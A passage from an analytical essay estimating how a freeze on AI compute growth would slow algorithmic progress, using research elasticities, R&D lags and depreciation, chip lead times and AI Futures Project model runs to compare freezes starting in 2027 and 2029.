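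But the catalogue leaves out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones, and much of the later testing at full size. It also leaves out methods that companies keep secret, which may require the most compute. Barnett acknowledges all three omissions. The cap would also apply to each developer separately, so a hundred teams with eight H100s each could still try a hundred ideas at once. A freeze limits total compute, which determines how many ideas the whole field can test.

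Another drawback of counting innovations is that it treats them all as equal. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. A cap on compute might have allowed its invention but prevented most of the benefit. The catalogue and the MIT experiments can suggest such different conclusions largely because Barnett measures the compute needed to find an algorithm, while Gundlach and colleagues measure the compute needed to benefit from one.

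One source of error has the opposite effect. Researchers with less compute would have designed smaller experiments, so they could have found some of the innovations above the cap while staying below it. Researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* listed ways to get more from limited compute, including running smaller trials and pursuing improvements that need no large experiments. They were discussing what plentiful AI labour could do, but human researchers could do the same more slowly.

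The growth in compute needed to develop new algorithms may matter more for a freeze than the amount needed now. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this rise, since the computing power a dollar buys rose about 1.3-fold a year. If each new idea needs 2.5 times as much compute to test as one from the year before, a fixed supply of compute would allow about a sixteenth as many tests after three years.

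Part of the growth in experiment size is probably habit, though. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware ran larger experiments, and people tend to use the chips they have. In a freeze, experiments might stop getting larger. Even on the existing trend, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A company with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could run several hundred experiments of that size at once, so for years a freeze at present levels would put few individual ideas out of reach. It would mainly limit how many ideas developers could try.

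### Developers with few chips

No leading laboratory has experienced a compute freeze, but American export controls have kept the best AI chips from Chinese developers. The best-known model built under these controls is DeepSeek-V3. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares the 2.8 million chip-hours used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run with the 30.8 million Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek produced a model close to the frontier with about an eleventh of the chip time, on H800s, which are less powerful than Meta's H100s.

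Josephson credits the result to better algorithms, including mixture-of-experts, less precise arithmetic, and a more compact way to keep track of earlier text. A shortage of chips gave DeepSeek a strong reason to develop such methods, which supports the idea that a freeze would redirect research. But Josephson adds that the most valuable of these methods work best at large scale. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American competitors but still enough to train a model with 671 billion parameters.

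The comparison makes working with few chips look easier than it would be in a worldwide freeze. It covers only the final run, not the experiments before it. DeepSeek's compute wasn't frozen, and the company could learn from competitors who had more. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and even that share is probably too high, since companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek also seemed to catch up within months with OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length. Epoch AI thinks this is easier to explain if DeepSeek trained its model partly on other models' output. A follower can save a great deal of compute in these ways, but if every developer's compute stopped growing, nobody would be ahead to supply the methods or the output.

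MiniMax and Z.ai spent only a minority of their R&D compute budgets on final training runs, which also suggests that experiments matter. If experiments contributed little, companies short of chips would have good reason to cut them and train larger models instead.

Barnett expects export controls to have little effect on the pace of algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for a typical innovation. Josephson expects the controls to slow progress by making the largest breakthroughs harder to find and confirm, while smaller improvements continue. In tests on a small version of GPT-2, Josephson's team got a combined 3.5-fold gain from three methods that they classed as useful at any scale. They estimated gains of 10- to 50-fold from methods that depend on scale, but took these figures from other people's work and ran no large tests.

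The researcher Tom Davidson has objected to this argument, saying that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer and fewer training runs worldwide are at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal most effects of scale. If that is right, it is also mildly reassuring for developers facing a freeze, since they could still run such experiments.

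### A range for the elasticity

An elasticity of 0.3 to 0.6 is defensible, with 0.4 as the best single value, when paired with a labour elasticity of about 0.24. A value below 0.3 would make it hard to explain why developers, including those with few chips, devote so much of their compute to experiments. Barnett's catalogue would support a much lower figure only if failures and large-scale tests used almost no compute. A value above 0.6 would mean that researchers can barely adapt to scarce compute, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's record. The range suits a freeze of a few years better than a permanent one, because the elasticity could drift up or down as the number of researchers per chip kept rising, depending on how well people can replace compute.

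The choice of elasticity within this range matters less than one might expect. After five years of a freeze, algorithmic progress would run at about 52% of its old speed with an elasticity of 0.3, 46% with 0.4 and 35% with 0.6. These figures assume that experiment compute would otherwise have grown about 2.3-fold a year and that labour keeps growing as before.

These percentages account only for the loss of experiments. A freeze would also immediately end any gains developers had been getting from running existing algorithms at larger scale. If those gains made up a third of the threefold yearly improvement in software efficiency, effective compute would grow at about 27% of its old rate at the start of the freeze, instead of 40%.

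## How do lags and depreciation change the estimate?

All these percentages assume that research takes effect at once and never loses its value. Economists who estimate the returns to research usually allow for a lag, depreciation, or both. In AI, the lag, L, is the time between spending on research and its effect on deployed models. Depreciation, δ, is the share of the research stock that loses its value each year. A lag postpones the effect of a freeze, and depreciation makes that effect larger once it arrives.

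### The equation with both added

The yearly change in the knowledge stock becomes:

yearly change in K = R(t − L) − δ × K

Here R(t − L) is research effort L years earlier. In the library, new books would arrive L years after the librarian ordered them, and a fixed share of the collection would fall apart each year.

Suppose research effort grew at a steady rate, r, before the freeze and stays flat afterwards. For the first L years nothing changes, because the research that reaches the stock dates from before the freeze, when effort was still growing. After that the additions stay level. The losses keep rising with the size of the stock until they cancel the additions, and K levels off at (r + δ)/δ times its size at the end of the lag. On the way there, u years after the lag ends, K grows at the rate:

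r × δ / ((r + δ) × e^(δu) − r)

As δ approaches zero, this turns into r/(1 + ru), the path without depreciation, and the ceiling disappears. If research effort triples every year before the freeze, r is 1.10 and the formula gives these growth rates:

| Depreciation per year | 1 year after the lag ends | 3 years | 5 years | Ceiling on K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.17 | None |
| 15% | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 8.3 times |
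| 40% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 3.8 times |

A rate of 0.26 means the stock grows by 29% a year, and a rate of 0.11 means 12%. If β is 1, software efficiency grows at the same rate as the stock.

Most of the slowdown comes from the freeze itself, whatever the depreciation rate. Three years after the lag ends, the stock has grown 4.3-fold with no depreciation, 3.7-fold at 15% and 2.9-fold at 40%. Without a freeze, it would have grown 27-fold.

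Depreciation matters less for AI than for most fields because so little AI research is old. When the lag ends, the speed of progress starts to fall at a yearly rate of r + δ (the growth rate of research plus the depreciation rate), so depreciation of 15% raises that rate from 1.10 to 1.25. In the US economy as a whole, where research grows only 4.2% a year, the same depreciation would more than quadruple the rate.

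Over decades, though, depreciation determines whether progress continues at all. The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) point out in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that under constant research spending, the stock of knowledge eventually stops growing. All research then goes to replacing knowledge as it loses its value, and productivity stops rising. Without depreciation, the same spending produces slow but endless progress.

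### Where economists get their numbers

The usual value of δ is 15%, but its history gives little reason for confidence in it. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008) recount in *Research Lags Revisited* that the economist Zvi Griliches tried rates of 0, 10 and 20% in a 1980 study and used 15% in a 1986 study. A 2007 review for official U.S. statistics covered five studies of particular industries, with estimates from −11% to 52%. A negative rate would mean that research gains value with age. The reviewer still concluded that 15 to 20% was about right for business research.

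By then, researchers habitually assumed a depreciation rate of 15%. Alston and Pardey cite a survey of 1,464 estimates of the returns to industrial research, in which 64% used exactly that rate and about 88% assumed no lag between spending on research and benefiting from it. Li and Hall, who studied business research, suggested a lag of two years. Hall has called depreciation "the central unsolved problem in the measurement of the returns to research".

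Agricultural economists use far longer lags. Alston and colleagues compared productivity in American states between 1949 and 2002 with public spending on farm research since 1890. The model fit best when the effects of research were spread over 35 to 50 years and peaked around year 24. Breeders need five to ten years to cross plants, test the offspring and multiply the seed. Farmers may then take another five to ten years to try and adopt the new variety. With 15% depreciation and no lag, research would lose more than half its effect within five years, before many projects had produced anything. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) tested the main lag models on American farm data in *R&D lags in economic models*. They rejected the models standard for industry and for whole economies, and preferred a 50-year lag.

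Lags this long change how we should read the record of American corn, whose yields rose in a straight line while research spending was roughly flat. If research has its largest effect after 24 years, much of the improvement in the 1980s and 1990s came from work done when spending was still growing. Alston and colleagues note that growth in research spending slowed in the mid-1970s, and that grain yields grew markedly more slowly after 1990 than in the previous four decades. They don't treat this as proof that the spending slowdown caused the yield slowdown. But people living through a freeze with a long lag would see the same pattern, with many good years followed by a slowdown with no obvious cause.

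Studies of public research also find long lags. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) used large postwar changes in the research budgets of five U.S. agencies, choosing measures that other economic events were unlikely to distort. When non-defence funding raised the government's stock of research by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. The gain became clear only 8 to 15 years after the funding changed, and the Dallas Fed puts the start of the steady rise at about eight years. For defence research, the paper found little evidence of any lasting gain within 15 years. These lags are not settled, because in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026) modelled the increases that Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, and productivity in the model began to rise within a few years.

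González, Montecino and Ramaswamy (2025) applied the earlier results to budget cuts in *Preliminary Estimates of the Macroeconomic Costs of Cutting Federal Funding*. If a government permanently cuts research spending by a quarter, a depreciating stock eventually shrinks by a quarter too. With their elasticity of 0.11, productivity falls by 2.75%. GDP falls further, by 3.8%, because private investment also shrinks, and the whole process takes 25 to 30 years. Under their assumptions, the cut lowers the level of GDP but not its long-run growth rate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, expects heavy losses sooner. Its *Twenty Percent Cut to Federal R&D Would Cost the US Economy* (2025) estimates that a 20% cut would cost $1 trillion over ten years, because each year's cut leaves the stock smaller for years afterwards.

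The lengths of these lags don't apply to AI, because a developer can adopt a better training method without waiting for a growing season or persuading thousands of farmers to try it. The developer can use the method in its next training run and then release the new model to all its users at once. Experiments take a few months, and training and testing take a few more, which suggests a lag of six months to a year. Some improvements arrive faster, such as code that makes an existing model cheaper to run, which can go into use within weeks. A new architecture has to wait until someone trains a model from scratch.

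### Do algorithms lose their value?

Some of what economists count as depreciation doesn't change the effect of a freeze. A company's research loses value to that company when a competitor copies it or invents something better, but neither makes anyone's technology worse. For example, if a rival copies a developer's secret training method, the developer loses an advantage, but the field as a whole becomes more efficient. Estimates of 15% for business research include these losses, so they are probably too high for the combined knowledge of all AI developers.

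In the equation, δ is strictly the rate at which the stock would shrink if all research stopped. Farm research depreciates this way because pests and diseases evolve to attack resistant crops, so breeders have to keep working just to hold yields steady. Algorithms have no close equivalent, since a developer that kept its code, data and chips could train the same model next year with the same number of operations.

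Some AI knowledge does age. Engineers write code for a particular generation of chips and have to redo part of it for the next. Training data goes out of date, and people leave with skills that nobody wrote down. Growth in compute can also turn a sensible method into a poor one, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Kaplan rule. A freeze would slow some of this ageing, because developers would change chips less often and the largest training runs would stop growing.

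A freeze could also make some knowledge useless for a while. Developers have worked on methods for training runs larger than any they have done so far, and they couldn't use those methods without more chips. This is not quite depreciation, because the work would regain its value as soon as compute started growing again.

We can't estimate the depreciation rate δ from past data. While research effort grows steadily, the stock grows at the same rate, so software efficiency grows at r/β whether δ is 0 or 40% a year. We could distinguish these cases only if the growth of research effort changed markedly.

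A depreciation rate between 0 and 15% seems most plausible for AI, with 40% as an extreme case. The table below shows how many years software falls behind with 15% depreciation and a one-year lag added to the earlier example. In that example, research effort grew 61% a year before the freeze, and continued labour growth preserved 30% of that growth afterwards.

| | After 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 12 years |
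|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lag or depreciation | 0.13 | 0.44 | 1.85 | 6.15 |
| 15% depreciation | 0.17 | 0.54 | 2.18 | 6.84 |
| One-year lag | 0 | 0.13 | 1.33 | 5.50 |
| Both | 0 | 0.17 | 1.58 | 6.15 |

The corrections for lag and depreciation cancel almost exactly after twelve years. Before that, the lag matters more, so a realistic freeze would have even less effect at first than the simple model implies. With a one-year lag, software would be only two months behind after two years, so the quality of new algorithms would provide almost no evidence of whether the freeze was working.

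### An adjustment that takes months

Whitfill and colleagues expect a much earlier effect. They study how slower growth in developers' compute would affect the time horizon of AI agents, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They leave out lags, depreciation, and the transition from one rate of progress to the next.

The starting assumption is that time horizon depends only on effective compute. Experiment compute is assumed to be the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving software faster and faster without more chips. Training and experiments are each assumed to keep a constant share of R&D compute. Under these assumptions, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

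This works only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this using their comparison of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured the Llama models' time horizons directly, though less carefully than usual, and estimated others from benchmark scores. They then fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting point for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for the different starting points.

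The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same body of text, so the ratio of training data to model size, and therefore training efficiency, varied between models. After a correction for this, the shared slope explained 95%. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families and some curvature remains.

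The slope is about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, this implies that time horizons double every 6.8 months, very close to the observed rate. Whitfill and colleagues also use the slope to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. The central estimate is close to Epoch AI's threefold.

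This test holds the algorithm fixed and varies the compute, so it measures the effect of training compute. It can't show how quickly researchers would stop finding better algorithms if a freeze stopped their experiment compute from growing.

#### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effects of a slowdown in compute growth. They converted OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, into compute. In these projections, compute growth stays near its old pace until about 2028 and then falls. They forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the forecast delay is seven years.

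Harder milestones are delayed longer because models reach the easier ones while compute is still growing fast. The delays also depend heavily on the slight curvature in the data. When Whitfill and colleagues assume that the benefit of extra compute shrinks as models grow, which fits the data a little better, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. Leaving out the transition probably makes all these delays somewhat too long, since algorithmic progress would take time to slow down.

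#### Why a freeze is different

Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of the adjustment "on the order of months" because compute is growing so fast. The half-life is the time it takes to close half the gap between the current speed of progress and its new long-run speed. They add that it would be slightly longer in a slowdown. In a freeze it would be far longer, because the adjustment depends on the growth that the freeze stops.

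When progress is near its new long-run speed, the gap between the two speeds closes at a yearly rate equal to the new growth rate of research effort plus δ. If effort keeps tripling every year, half the gap closes in under eight months, as Whitfill and colleagues say. This takes 15 months if the growth rate of effort halves, and more than six years if it falls to a tenth of its old value. With no growth and no depreciation, progress loses half its speed in 11 months and half of the remaining speed in another 22.

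The stock reflects new conditions only once new research outweighs old research. That happens quickly while effort triples every year, because each year's work soon exceeds all earlier work combined. Once effort is flat, each year adds only as much as the year before, so research from the years of rapid growth remains a large share of the stock for a long time.

Depreciation would speed up the adjustment by removing older work. At 15% a year, half the remaining gap would close in about four and a half years even if research effort didn't grow. For that to happen in six months, the field would have to lose three-quarters of its knowledge every year, and nothing about AI algorithms suggests losses on that scale.

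The disagreement is almost entirely about timing. In an appendix that adds researchers to the model, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth while hiring continued would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would eventually reduce the growth of time horizons by about 90%. The example based on the AI Futures Project's inputs gives nearly the same result, with effective compute eventually growing at 12% of its former rate, a reduction of 88%.

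The first year looks quite different, though. Suppose a model can complete eight-hour tasks half the time when a freeze begins. Without the freeze, its successor a year later would manage tasks of about 27 hours. With the freeze, the successor would still manage only eight-hour tasks under the main equation in Whitfill and colleagues' paper. If algorithmic progress instead slows gradually, as in the example without a lag, it would manage tasks of about 12 hours.

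### Construction, wear and training time

Before research lags even begin, a law against adding compute may take time to affect the number of working chips. Epoch AI estimates how long developers have to wait for each way of getting more compute:

| Step | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting a few thousand chips | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
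| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Expanding a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The delay before a freeze takes effect depends on which stage of this chain the law restricts. A ban on switching on additional chips would work immediately. A ban on starting new data centres would let those already under construction open over the next year or two, and a ban on new chip factories alone would hardly affect chip supply for four or five years. The Senate's moratorium would avoid most of the construction lag, because it would also stop work on half-finished sites.

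Lead times also grow with the size of the project. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year. On the 2025 trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030, but longer lead times would push it back to about 2035. These estimates are rough, and a determined company can build faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. If Epoch AI is right, though, a growing share of future compute is under construction at any given time, so a later ban on new projects would take longer to have an effect.

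Chips still fail during a freeze, which may or may not allow owners to replace them. If 10% of chips failed each year and owners could not replace them, only 59% would be left after five years, so the freeze would become a slow compute cut. With an elasticity of 0.4, the failures would reduce research effort by about 4% a year. That would offset roughly 30% of the growth that labour supplies in the example, so research effort would still grow, but more slowly.

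Replacing failed chips could instead make compute grow. If a law limits only the number of chips, owners could replace each failed H100 with a newer chip that has three times its computing power. If 10% of chips failed every year, compute would grow by about 20% in the first year. To hold compute constant, a freeze therefore has to limit total computing power, not just buildings or the number of chips.

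Aging chips would become a problem only some years into a freeze. With capacity growing 2.6-fold a year beforehand, only about 6% of it would be more than three years old when the freeze began. If chips fail mainly because of age, developers would lose few of them in the first years.

Training time adds another lag. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some delay between obtaining compute and deploying a model is unavoidable. A freeze would probably lengthen this delay. When chips and algorithms are improving quickly, a developer gains little from a very long training run, because a rival that starts later can use more chips and better methods. Slower improvement reduces the rival's advantage, which makes longer runs more worthwhile.

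Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date and can't change its chips or algorithms after the training run begins. The best length for the run is then one divided by the growth rate of effective compute. That is about four and a half months if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and 11 months if training compute stops growing but software efficiency still triples every year. In the second case, the longer run would give the developer about a third more effective compute on the chosen date than the shorter one. This is a one-off gain, and developers would have to wait longer between finding a better algorithm and using it.

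### Two ways to count training compute

This calculation treats each model as the product of one run on a fixed set of chips. But developers often continue training a model after its first release, so some forecasters count all the training a developer has ever done. Training compute is then a stock that keeps growing during a freeze because the existing chips are still running.

The usual method, which the AI Futures Model follows, is to multiply all past training compute by current software efficiency. An alternative is to multiply each year's training compute by that year's efficiency and add up the results. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of training compute in a year when software efficiency is 1, and another 100 the next year, when it is 3. The usual method gives 200 × 3 = 600, while the alternative gives 100 × 1 + 100 × 3 = 400.

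The figure of 600 is too high because it counts the first year's training as if the developer had used algorithms that nobody had yet discovered. To benefit from a better algorithm, a developer has to use compute to run it.

While everything grows steadily, both methods give the same growth rate of fifteenfold a year. Their results differ when the growth of compute changes. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which algorithmic progress slows gradually, and compares them with counting only the largest single run. Effective compute starts at 1 in each case.

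| Method | After 1 year of a freeze | After 5 years | Years behind after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stocks | 6.8 | About 290 | 2.9 |
| Add up each year's training | 5.6 | About 140 | 3.2 |
| Largest single run | 2.6 | 32 | 3.7 |
| No freeze | 15 | About 760,000 | 0 |

The best method depends on how much of a model developers can keep. If they can go on improving the same model for years, adding up each year's training is most realistic. If an important new algorithm requires a new architecture, they have to start again, and the size of the largest run they can do matters more. Developers do some of both, so a delay of a little over three years is a reasonable estimate for a five-year freeze with these inputs.

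The choice of method changes the answer for a freeze by less than a year, but it matters much more for a sudden compute cut. If a developer lost 90% of its chips, adding up each year's training would show progress slowing sharply at once, because the developer could apply its algorithms to only a tenth as much new training. Multiplying the stocks would show a much milder slowdown, because every new algorithm would still raise the value of all the training done before the cut.

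## Why does a freeze in 2027 delay AI more than one in 2029?

The freeze's start date can change the estimated delay by a decade, while the choice of method can change it by months or a few years. Runs of the AI Futures Project's model in 2026 show this for two milestones, the Automated Coder (AC) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The runs covered a world without a freeze and two worlds in which training and experiment compute stop growing, at the start of either 2027 or 2029.

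| Run | AC arrives | Time from AC to ASI | ASI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | Early 2030 | 1.33 years | Mid-2031 |
| Freeze from the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years | After 2044 |
| Freeze from the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years | Early 2035 |

The 2027 freeze makes the wait for AC about four times as long, roughly 12 years instead of three, counting from the start of the freeze. The 2029 freeze makes it less than twice as long, 2.2 years instead of 1.2.

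A freeze in 2029 would triple the time from AC to ASI, because AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments. This is probably a slight underestimate, since the model leaves out AI's help in designing better chips, which would bring ASI sooner without a freeze. The 2029 freeze would therefore delay AC by only a year but ASI by more than three.

All three runs use a single value for each parameter, the one that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher on the project's team, considered most likely. A date like March 2031 is therefore less certain than it looks. The large difference in delay between the two freezes is more trustworthy than either date, because a much simpler calculation reproduces most of it.

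### The distance to the milestone

Suppose that half of all progress comes from training compute and half from software. When a freeze begins, the training half stops at once. The software half slows gradually, following the earlier example in which research effort grew 61% a year before the freeze (r = 0.476) and labour keeps 30% of that growth going (s = 0.3). If a milestone is D years away at the old speed, the wait under a freeze is:

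t = ln(1 + s × (e^(2rD) − 1)) / (s × r)

The 2 is there because software now has to supply all the progress instead of half of it.

| Time to the milestone without a freeze | Time with a freeze | Delay | Wait multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 2.2 |
| 1.2 years | 3.5 years | 2.3 years | 2.9 |
| 3 years | 12.4 years | 9.4 years | 4.1 |
| 6 years | 32 years | 26 years | 5.3 |

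Progress falls to half speed on the first day of the freeze, so even a very close milestone takes about twice as long to reach. Software progress then slows too, and in the very long run it settles at 30% of its old speed. Overall progress is then 15% as fast as before, and the wait for a milestone approaches 6.7 times its original length.

The delay caused by a freeze grows much faster than the time a milestone would take without one. When that time rises from 1.2 years to three, an increase of 1.8 years, the wait under a freeze rises by nine years.

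This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much a freeze slows AI. The milestone that would have been three years away takes 12 years to reach under the freeze, so "four times slower" is a fair summary of that case. But applying the same figure to the 2029 freeze would put AC 4.8 years away, more than double the wait in the full model.

The results for distant milestones also depend far more on the inputs than those for near ones. If labour supplied 70% of the growth in research effort instead of 30%, the three-year milestone would take 7.6 years instead of 12.4, but the three-month one would still take about six months. If training compute supplied 60% of progress, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate, the three-year milestone would take 17 years. We can be fairly sure that an early freeze causes a long delay, but depending on these inputs it could be about five years or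 about fourteen.

### What two more years of growth add

The table compares milestones at different distances, but varying the start of the freeze for a single milestone shows why waiting matters so much. A milestone that is three years away without a freeze arrives in 12.4 years if the freeze begins now. If compute grows for two more years first, only one year's worth of progress remains, which takes 2.7 years under the freeze. The milestone then arrives after 4.7 years in total, 7.7 years sooner than if the freeze began now.

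About five years of the 2027 freeze's extra delay come from losing the compute growth that would precede a 2029 freeze. In those two years, developers would expand their experiment compute four- to ninefold and train much larger models. Under a 2027 freeze, they would need about seven years to make the same progress.

The other 2.7 years come from the shortfall that builds up during a freeze. Developers who froze at once would start the last year's worth of progress seven years into the freeze, at a fifth of the old speed, and would take about five and a half years to finish it. Developers who froze later would start it just as their freeze began, with a research programme that had been growing fast until then. They would start at half the old speed and finish in half the time.

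A freeze in 2029 delays AI less than one in 2027 because developers have less progress left to make when it begins. The extra compute they accumulate by 2029 doesn't reduce the percentage by which a freeze slows progress. If compute growth has been steady, that percentage is the same one year into either freeze, and the same five years into either.

A 2029 freeze would also prevent less growth, because growth is likely to be slower by then. In the AI Futures Model's inputs, experiment compute grows about threefold a year now and twofold a year by 2030, if AI doesn't transform the economy first. Annual growth in human labour falls from twofold to 1.5-fold. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also forecasts that training compute and staff will grow more slowly, and that this will slow AI progress unless AI's contribution to research makes up for it.

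The change in growth rates matters less than the other two causes. At today's rates, a milestone that is 1.2 years away without a freeze would take 3.9 years with one, compared with 3.3 years at the rates projected for 2030. The effect could be somewhat larger, because slower growth in training compute also reduces the share of progress that stops on the first day of a freeze.

### Where the full model gives a different answer

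For a freeze in 2027, the simple version and the full model give almost the same result, 12.4 years and about 12. This is partly luck, because the simple version leaves out two effects that seem roughly to cancel over a 12-year freeze. AI systems that take over coding work would add to research labour during the freeze and shorten the wait. But extra coding labour is worth less and less when the number of experiments is fixed, and in the full model it can never raise research effort more than 15-fold.

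For a freeze in 2029, the simple version gives a wait of 3.5 years and the full model gives 2.2. A more gradual slowdown in software progress can't explain the difference. Even if software progress didn't slow at all, losing the half of progress that comes from growth in training compute would double the wait from 1.2 years to 2.4, which is still longer than the full model's 2.2. So in the full model, either software progress must speed up during the freeze or training compute must matter less than the simple version assumes.

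A freeze in 2027 probably causes a longer delay both because AI supplies less research labour then and because the shortage of experiments has more time to slow progress. By 2029 in the full model, AI is about a year from doing all of a company's coding. It already supplies a lot of research labour, which keeps growing as the AI improves, and the shortage of experiments has little time to slow progress.

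Training compute probably matters less because the simple version counts only the largest training run. We can instead count all past training and multiply it by current software efficiency. If training compute grew fivefold a year before the freeze, this change cuts the wait for the 1.2-year milestone from 3.5 years to 1.9, and the wait for the three-year milestone from 12.4 years to 7.9. The full model's results fall between those of the two methods for both milestones.

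The two methods differ by less than a year of progress at the old speed. But once progress has slowed to a fifth of that speed, developers need about four years to make up the difference.

The AI Futures Project has changed its model since these runs. The August 2026 version, described in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), explicitly simulates the leading developer's training run, because a better algorithm helps only after someone has trained a model with it. This makes the period after AC somewhat longer, even without a freeze. The project hadn't updated the model's data on compute and labour since December 2025, and Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, now expected more spending on AI than those data imply. More spending would bring AC closer, and a freeze would then remove more growth.

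### The forecasts move to 2027

Everything so far assumes that AC arrives in 2030, but the people who built the model no longer expect that. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that by August the team's medians ranged from 2027 to 2030.

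A larger change came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main result, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), was that Anthropic's score on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

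METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Using METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

The model, which the AI Futures Project introduced in December 2025, forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. This assumption helps explain the miss. The default date of 2030 in the freeze runs also depends on it, and METR's findings suggest that the assumption was wrong.

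Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will reach a later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

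*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives July 2027 as the AI Futures Project's median for TED-AI. That date can only fit the team members who expect TED-AI sooner, since anyone who puts the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35% must have a median in 2028 or later. It is still useful for testing what a freeze could do if the short forecasts are right. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from METR's report, that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

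### What a freeze in 2027 would then delay

A freeze that began in January 2027 would have six months to affect a milestone due in July. Applying the simple version to several possible dates, with both ways of counting training compute, gives these delays:

| Milestone due without a freeze | Delay if only the largest run counts | Delay if all past training counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 8 months | 6 weeks |
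| July 2028 | 3.2 years | 1.2 years |
| February 2029 | 5.4 years | 2.4 years |
| January 2030 | 9.4 years | 4.9 years |

If the milestone is due in July 2027 instead of January 2030, the freeze delays it less than a tenth as much. The milestone would then arrive between August 2027 and March 2028.

Starting on time also matters more for a 2027 freeze. Congress is very unlikely to pass one by January 2027. A freeze that began in April would start only three months before the milestone was due and would delay it by three and a half months at most. A freeze that began in August would be too late to delay it.

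The delay would probably be shorter than eight months, because nearly all of that estimate comes from training compute immediately ceasing to grow. A company that expected a decisive breakthrough by summer could keep its training compute growing by moving chips from other uses into one large run. Six months is also too short for the loss of experiments to matter much, and because of research lags, most of the algorithms in a model released in July 2027 already exist.

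The cause of the recent acceleration is another reason to expect a short delay. According to 凤凰网, METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, though the public version of the report omits the evidence for this. A freeze would have removed the cause if it had been faster compute growth, but if the cause is AI systems doing research, they could continue using the chips that developers already have.

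The table's arithmetic is least reliable here because it assumes steady progress before the freeze, while the forecasts for 2027 rely on progress speeding up. A milestone that is six months away if progress accelerates would take longer to reach at a steady pace, so a freeze that also stopped the acceleration would delay it by more than eight months.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that from January 2027, AI companies should use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable. It roughly estimates that this would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year. In its example of a company today, this work takes 64% of compute, so the cap would cut that compute by about three-quarters. If a cut that large causes a delay of about a year on these timelines, a freeze, which wouldn't cut any of that compute, should cause a considerably shorter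 delay. This fits the first row of the table.

Shorter timelines reduce the effect of a freeze more than that of a compute cut, because a freeze only blocks growth that hasn't happened yet. If advanced AI were three years away, developers would be counting on many times their present compute, and a freeze would prevent all of that growth. If it were six months away, they would already have most of the chips they were going to use.

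### If the forecast is wrong

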